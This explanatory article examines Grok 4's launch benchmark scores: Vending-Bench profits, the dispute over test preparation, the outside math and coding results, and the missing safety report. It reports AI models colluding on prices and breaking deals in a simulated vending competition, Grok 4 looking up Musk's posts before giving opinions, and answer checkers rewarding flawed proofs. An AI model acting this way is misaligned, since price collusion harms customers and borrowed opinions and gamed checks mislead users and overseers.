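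The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the web for products, emails suppliers about prices, and places orders. When the goods arrive, it moves them from storage into the machine and sets the prices. The simulation calculates sales from price, weather, season and day of the week. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes these rules for the later version of the test, and the original worked in much the same way. A model that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and ten days of missed fees would bankrupt it.

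In the original version, the score is the model's net worth at the end, which includes cash and the value of unsold stock. Here are the results from the launch, with the $500 of starting money taken off in the last column:

| Who ran the business | Net worth | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (average of five runs) | $4,694 | $4,194 |
| Claude Opus 4 (average) | $2,077 | $1,577 |
| Human | $844 | $344 |

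Grok 4 made about 2.7 times as much profit as Opus 4. Five runs are a small sample, but even Grok 4's worst run ended with $3,333, well above Opus 4's average. The lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, and in that respect the result is more reliable than the one on ARC-AGI-2. Musk's estimate of $4.7 billion from a million machines was too high even if real machines did as well as the simulated one, because it counted $500 million of starting money as income.

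The comparison with people is much weaker because Andon Labs' human baseline comes from one person, who had never done the task before. That is not enough to conclude that Grok 4 ran the business better than people generally would.

Vending-Bench has no list of answers that could leak, but Andon Labs had publicly described the set-up months before the launch, so a developer could have built a similar simulation and trained a model in it. Nobody has shown that xAI did this.

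### A harder second version

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the main changes. Some suppliers now try to take advantage of the model, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Each run covers a simulated year. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts.

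Grok 4 made about $2,000 in this version, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, a model four months newer. Grok 4 had made $4,694 in the earlier version, though its two scores are not strictly comparable. The change in scoring may explain some of the drop, but Grok 4 probably also coped badly with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, which any real business has to handle.

Andon Labs also changed its human baseline. It estimated that a person with a strong strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, more than 30 times Grok 4's result. The $844 figure, by contrast, was what an actual beginner made. Grok 4's result looks very good next to the beginner's and very poor next to the estimate, but neither figure measures how an experienced vending operator would do.

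The simulation leaves out the cost of running the model. A typical run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $900 to $1,500 at Grok 4's price. If Grok 4 used that many, the cost would have equaled most or all of its simulated profit of about $1,500.

Newer models earn more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 passed $7,000. In August 2026, Andon Labs reported on a version in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began to coordinate their prices, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

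### Andon Labs' customers

Andon Labs also had dealings with the companies whose models it compared. By August 2025, it had placed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, reportedly including xAI's. AI models chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and for a fee Andon Labs could help with physical work such as restocking. Andon Labs' founders discuss machines run by Claude and Grok in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*.

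Andon Labs' ties to Anthropic went back further. Its founders began by testing models for dangerous capabilities on Anthropic's behalf, according to The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026). *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the vending machine they installed at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Andon Labs gained publicity from appearing at xAI's launch, but the result it presented there put Grok 4 ahead of a model from one of its earliest clients. That makes deliberate bias towards xAI less likely, though a replication by an outside team would be better evidence.

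## Capability or test preparation: the dispute over the scores

The main critics of the launch complained that Grok 4 did better on tests than in ordinary use, because xAI had trained it with tests in mind. They did not accuse xAI of faking its scores. The slang for a model trained this way is "benchmaxxed". A model trained mostly on exam questions may be little help to a customer with a messy task at work.

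### The case for capability

Outsiders had measured several of the scores, including one on hidden puzzles. Epoch AI criticized some of xAI's charts but concluded that Grok 4 had reached the frontier of AI mathematics, which it called impressive for such a young company.

Epoch's reviewer also tried Grok 4 on simple problems with a trap in them. One asks how many trucks, each able to carry 2,000 pounds, are needed to deliver 80 flagstones weighing 75 pounds each. The answer is four, because a truck can hold only 26 whole flagstones and three trucks would leave two behind. The trap is to divide the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 and answer three. Through the API, Grok 4 got this right ten times out of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro three times and OpenAI's o4-mini never. On a geometry puzzle based on a children's toy, the three models scored six, three and zero out of ten.

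Two problems are a very small test, and Grok 4 got the flagstone question wrong about half the time in xAI's web app. But a model that had only learned to produce plausible exam answers would probably have been misled by both problems more often than its rivals were.

Some sceptics accepted that xAI had caught up. The forecaster Peter Wildeford paid to try Grok 4, found it no better or worse on average than Claude 4 or o3, and concluded, with regret, that xAI now had a frontier model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was less comfortable with the scores. In *xAI's Grok 4* (2025), he called the model "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked" but also a major technical achievement.

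### The case for test preparation

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the fullest argument against the scores. He thought xAI's staff had strong incentives to deliver high scores and had made them a main goal of an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, though he thought this was "not exactly" cheating. In his view, Grok 4 did well on tasks that resembled its training, especially exam questions in mathematics and physics, and did worse the less a task resembled that training. He also thought Musk wanted to be able to say "world's smartest" because it would help xAI raise money.

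*Vibe Check* (2025), from the media and software company Every, similarly calls Grok 4 smart but apparently overtrained on benchmarks, and cites the physicist Casey Handmer. Handmer found that Grok 4 routinely solved Olympiad-style physics problems but did poorly on questions where the reasoning mattered more than the answer. When someone asked how o3 and Claude 4 had done on the same questions, though, he replied, "Worse. But not by much." The example therefore shows a weakness that leading models shared at the time and that was slightly milder in Grok 4.

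Every's engineers were used to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and xAI had no equivalent. This accounted for much of Every's reluctance to use Grok 4, apart from any concern about overfitting. Every's own tests gave mixed results. Grok 4 was worse than Claude Opus 4 at judging whether a piece of writing would hold a reader's attention, but it matched o3 at Diplomacy, a board game of strategy and negotiation. Diplomacy has no answer key, so exam practice doesn't obviously explain that result.

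### How practice can raise a score without leaked answers

Reinforcement learning on exam questions can teach a model mathematics, but it also teaches anything else that helps produce the official answer.

Guessing is the simplest example. Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for admitting ignorance. A model that guessed on all the multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the exam, would get up to a fifth of them right and gain as much as five points overall without knowing anything more. Leading models probably all guess, so this doesn't explain Grok 4's lead. But five points is more than Grok 4's 3.8-point lead over Gemini when both worked without tools.

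An answer checker can also reward bad reasoning. Epoch AI gave Grok 4 a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The task is to find how many attempts the snail needs to be sure of getting across, and the answer is three. Grok 4 failed to solve the problem in ten tries, but several times it answered three and gave a strategy that doesn't work for some arrangements of the monsters. A checker that compared only the final number would have marked those responses correct, and training on them would have made the faulty reasoning more likely.

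Practice can also build real but narrow skills. Epoch attributed Grok 4's gains on school competitions to its more reliable execution of long calculations. One problem asks for the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The official solution works up to the hexagon from triangles and rectangles. Grok 4 instead placed the hexagon on a coordinate grid and evaluated a quadruple integral, and it was the first model to solve the problem in MathArena's tests. This skill helps much less with problems that nobody knows how to turn into a calculation.

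### The $200 billion valuation

News reports lend some support to Mowshowitz's point about money. *Musk's xAI seeks up to $200 billion valuation in new funding*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, reported that xAI was in talks to raise funds at a valuation of up to $200 billion and had waited for Grok 4's release before going ahead. Reuters' *Musk's xAI seeks up to $200 billion valuation in next funding round* (2025) cited a *Financial Times* report that put the valuation between $170 billion and $200 billion.

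Musk denied it on X, writing that xAI was "not seeking funding right now". Two months later, Bloomberg Government's *Musk's XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the company had raised more than $10 billion at that valuation. All these reports relied on unnamed sources.

The timing suggests that the launch mattered to xAI's fundraising, which gave the company a reason to want high scores. But any AI company raising money has the same motive, and investors would have welcomed a strong launch whether the scores came from general ability or test preparation, so the motive can't establish which produced them.

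### Results from outside the launch

Tests that xAI left out of its presentation are more useful for deciding between the two accounts.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4 | Leader when Grok 4 was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Solve unpublished mathematics problems | 14% and 12% in two runs | o4-mini, 19% |
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write full proofs | 12%, or 21% with xAI's prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32% |
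| Aider Polyglot | Write and correct programs | 79.6%, fourth | o3-pro, 84.9% |
| Deep Research Bench | Research questions on the web | First | Grok 4 |
| Yupp | Give answers that users prefer | 66th | GPT-4.5 |

FrontierMath's problems range from advanced undergraduate work to early research. Of the models Epoch AI had run on it, only o4-mini beat Grok 4. Across its two runs, Grok 4 solved six problems that none of the others had. It also solved one of 48 problems in the much harder Tier 4. Mowshowitz took the result as a sign that Grok 4's other scores had been gamed, while Epoch treated it as a reassuring check.

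Epoch's reading is more convincing. Memorised answers can't explain Grok 4's second place on FrontierMath's hidden problems, and the model in first place came from OpenAI, which had exclusive access to FrontierMath problems. But FrontierMath mostly asks for a single final answer, as Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena*, so its scores can't rule out that Grok 4 benefited from practice with the format.

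The Olympiad does test a different format, written proofs. It took place in July 2025, just after the launch, so Grok 4 could not have trained on the problems. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best one in a knockout tournament. Two human judges then marked the winning proof blind. Grok 4 earned 5 of 42 points. Most of the solutions it had rejected gave only a final answer, with no argument.

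xAI then suggested a short prompt that it had used in Grok 4's training. With this prompt Grok 4 wrote longer solutions and its score rose to 21%, but no single attempt earned more than three points out of seven. xAI's own staff had given Grok 4 Heavy 61.9% on the US Olympiad, a contest of similar difficulty. Heavy is the stronger system, though Epoch thought that choosing the best of 32 solutions should come fairly close to how it works.

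The best evidence for the test-preparation argument is Grok 4's result on the Olympiad, where models had to write proofs and Grok 4 mostly wrote final answers. Training that rewards only final answers gives a model no practice in writing proofs. The Olympiad's difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because Gemini faced the same problems and scored more than twice as high. On four competitions that ask only for answers, Balunović and colleagues measured an average of 90.4% for Grok 4 and 79.5% for Gemini.

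The four competitions took place before Grok 4's release, so leaked problems may also have helped it there. Balunović and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than expected. AIME 2024 was one of the seven tests in the Artificial Analysis index when Grok 4 ranked first, but its rivals had probably benefited from the same leak.

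However, a model with a low Olympiad score may be capable of more. Google and OpenAI reported 83% for unreleased systems, and Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported the same score for the public Gemini 2.5 Pro with better prompts and supporting software. Musk called Google and OpenAI's achievement "borderline trivial for AI". In response, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* cited Grok 4's score of 11.9%.

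The programming result is weaker evidence about overfitting. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the test as 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages, with a second attempt after the model sees which checks its program failed. In a copy of the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, Grok 4 trails o3 by 1.7 percentage points, or about four exercises, which is too small a gap to show which model is better. It trails o3-pro by about twelve exercises. The exercises are public and a program marks them, so they resemble the tasks xAI used in training. Any advantage Grok 4 gained from that training was not enough to put it first. The result counts against the claim that Grok 4 is "the smartest AI in the world", but it does not explain why the model did so well on exams.

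*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives the capability side its best result outside mathematics. It sets 89 research tasks on saved copies of web pages, so changes to the web don't affect the comparison. Grok 4 was strong at finding a figure and checking a claim, but weaker at gathering evidence and tracing a statement to its original source.

Other people's experience fits this result. Two mathematicians who tried Grok 4 for Epoch AI, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, were very impressed by how well it found relevant papers, though they considered its proofs inadequate for research. When Lambert asked for a map of his articles by topic, Grok 4 found far more of them than OpenAI's Deep Research did. But Grok 4 gave up when he asked it to rank railway stations by distance from a McDonald's. Searching for information is much closer to ordinary work than taking an exam,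 so these results are hard to dismiss as test preparation.

Yupp is a website where people try models on their own questions and vote for the answers they prefer. After about 6,000 uses, Grok 4 ranked 66th, below Grok 3. Yupp blamed its slow replies, but GPT-4.5 was also very slow and had the highest score. Votes depend on style and layout as well as accuracy, and users often can't tell whether the answer to a hard question is right. The ranking is poor evidence that 65 models were more capable than Grok 4, but it does show that many people disliked its answers. Reviewers who otherwise disagreed about Grok 4 mostly agreed that it wrote badly.

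### The ARC score in a congressional record

The record of a US House hearing on 16 July 2025, within a week of the launch, includes The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), an article about the broadcaster Glenn Beck. It describes ARC-AGI as a test of how close an AI system is to artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any intellectual task a human can. The article gives Grok 4's score as 16.2%, which Beck took as a sign that this was "the last year that we have before things get really weird".

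A score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't mean that a system is 16% of the way to general intelligence. A tiny program that can only solve puzzles had scored half as much, and ARC Prize's own president had made a much more modest claim about the result.

The article also reports Beck saying that Grok 4 scored 100% on any test in any field, which xAI's own slides contradicted. Including the article in the hearing record doesn't mean the committee agreed with it, but lawmakers who relied on it would have badly misunderstood what Grok 4 had done.

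### The missing safety report

xAI showed benchmark scores at the launch but published no safety test results that night. Every reported that a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, publicly criticised xAI for the omission. On the livestream, Musk spoke about safety only in general terms, saying that the most important thing is for AI to be "maximally truth seeking", according to Metacast's transcript.

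xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. By then xAI had already announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense.

Users, including Willison, had meanwhile found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial topics. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for the views of Musk or the company. xAI changed Grok 4's instructions to prevent this. The four headline benchmarks could not have revealed the problem because none of them includes questions that call for an opinion.

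### Musk's forecasts

Musk said on the stream that tests written for humans would soon mean nothing for AI, and that the only test left would be whether things work in reality, such as whether a new rocket reaches orbit or a new medicine works. He then made forecasts that could be checked this way. According to Metacast's transcript, he expected Grok to discover useful new technology by the end of 2026. He thought it might discover new physics in 2026 and would almost certainly do so within two years, by July 2027.

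Neither deadline had passed by early December 2026. The forecasts also cover later Grok models, so a discovery by one of those models would prove Musk right without showing that Grok 4's exam scores were a sign of it.

People described more modest scientific uses for Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI said that the Arc Institute, a biomedical research centre unrelated to ARC Prize, was using it to go through experiment logs and pick out promising hypotheses. Panova tried it on a problem from her research. It found obscure formulas that she thought even experts might not know, but then miscalculated the answer.
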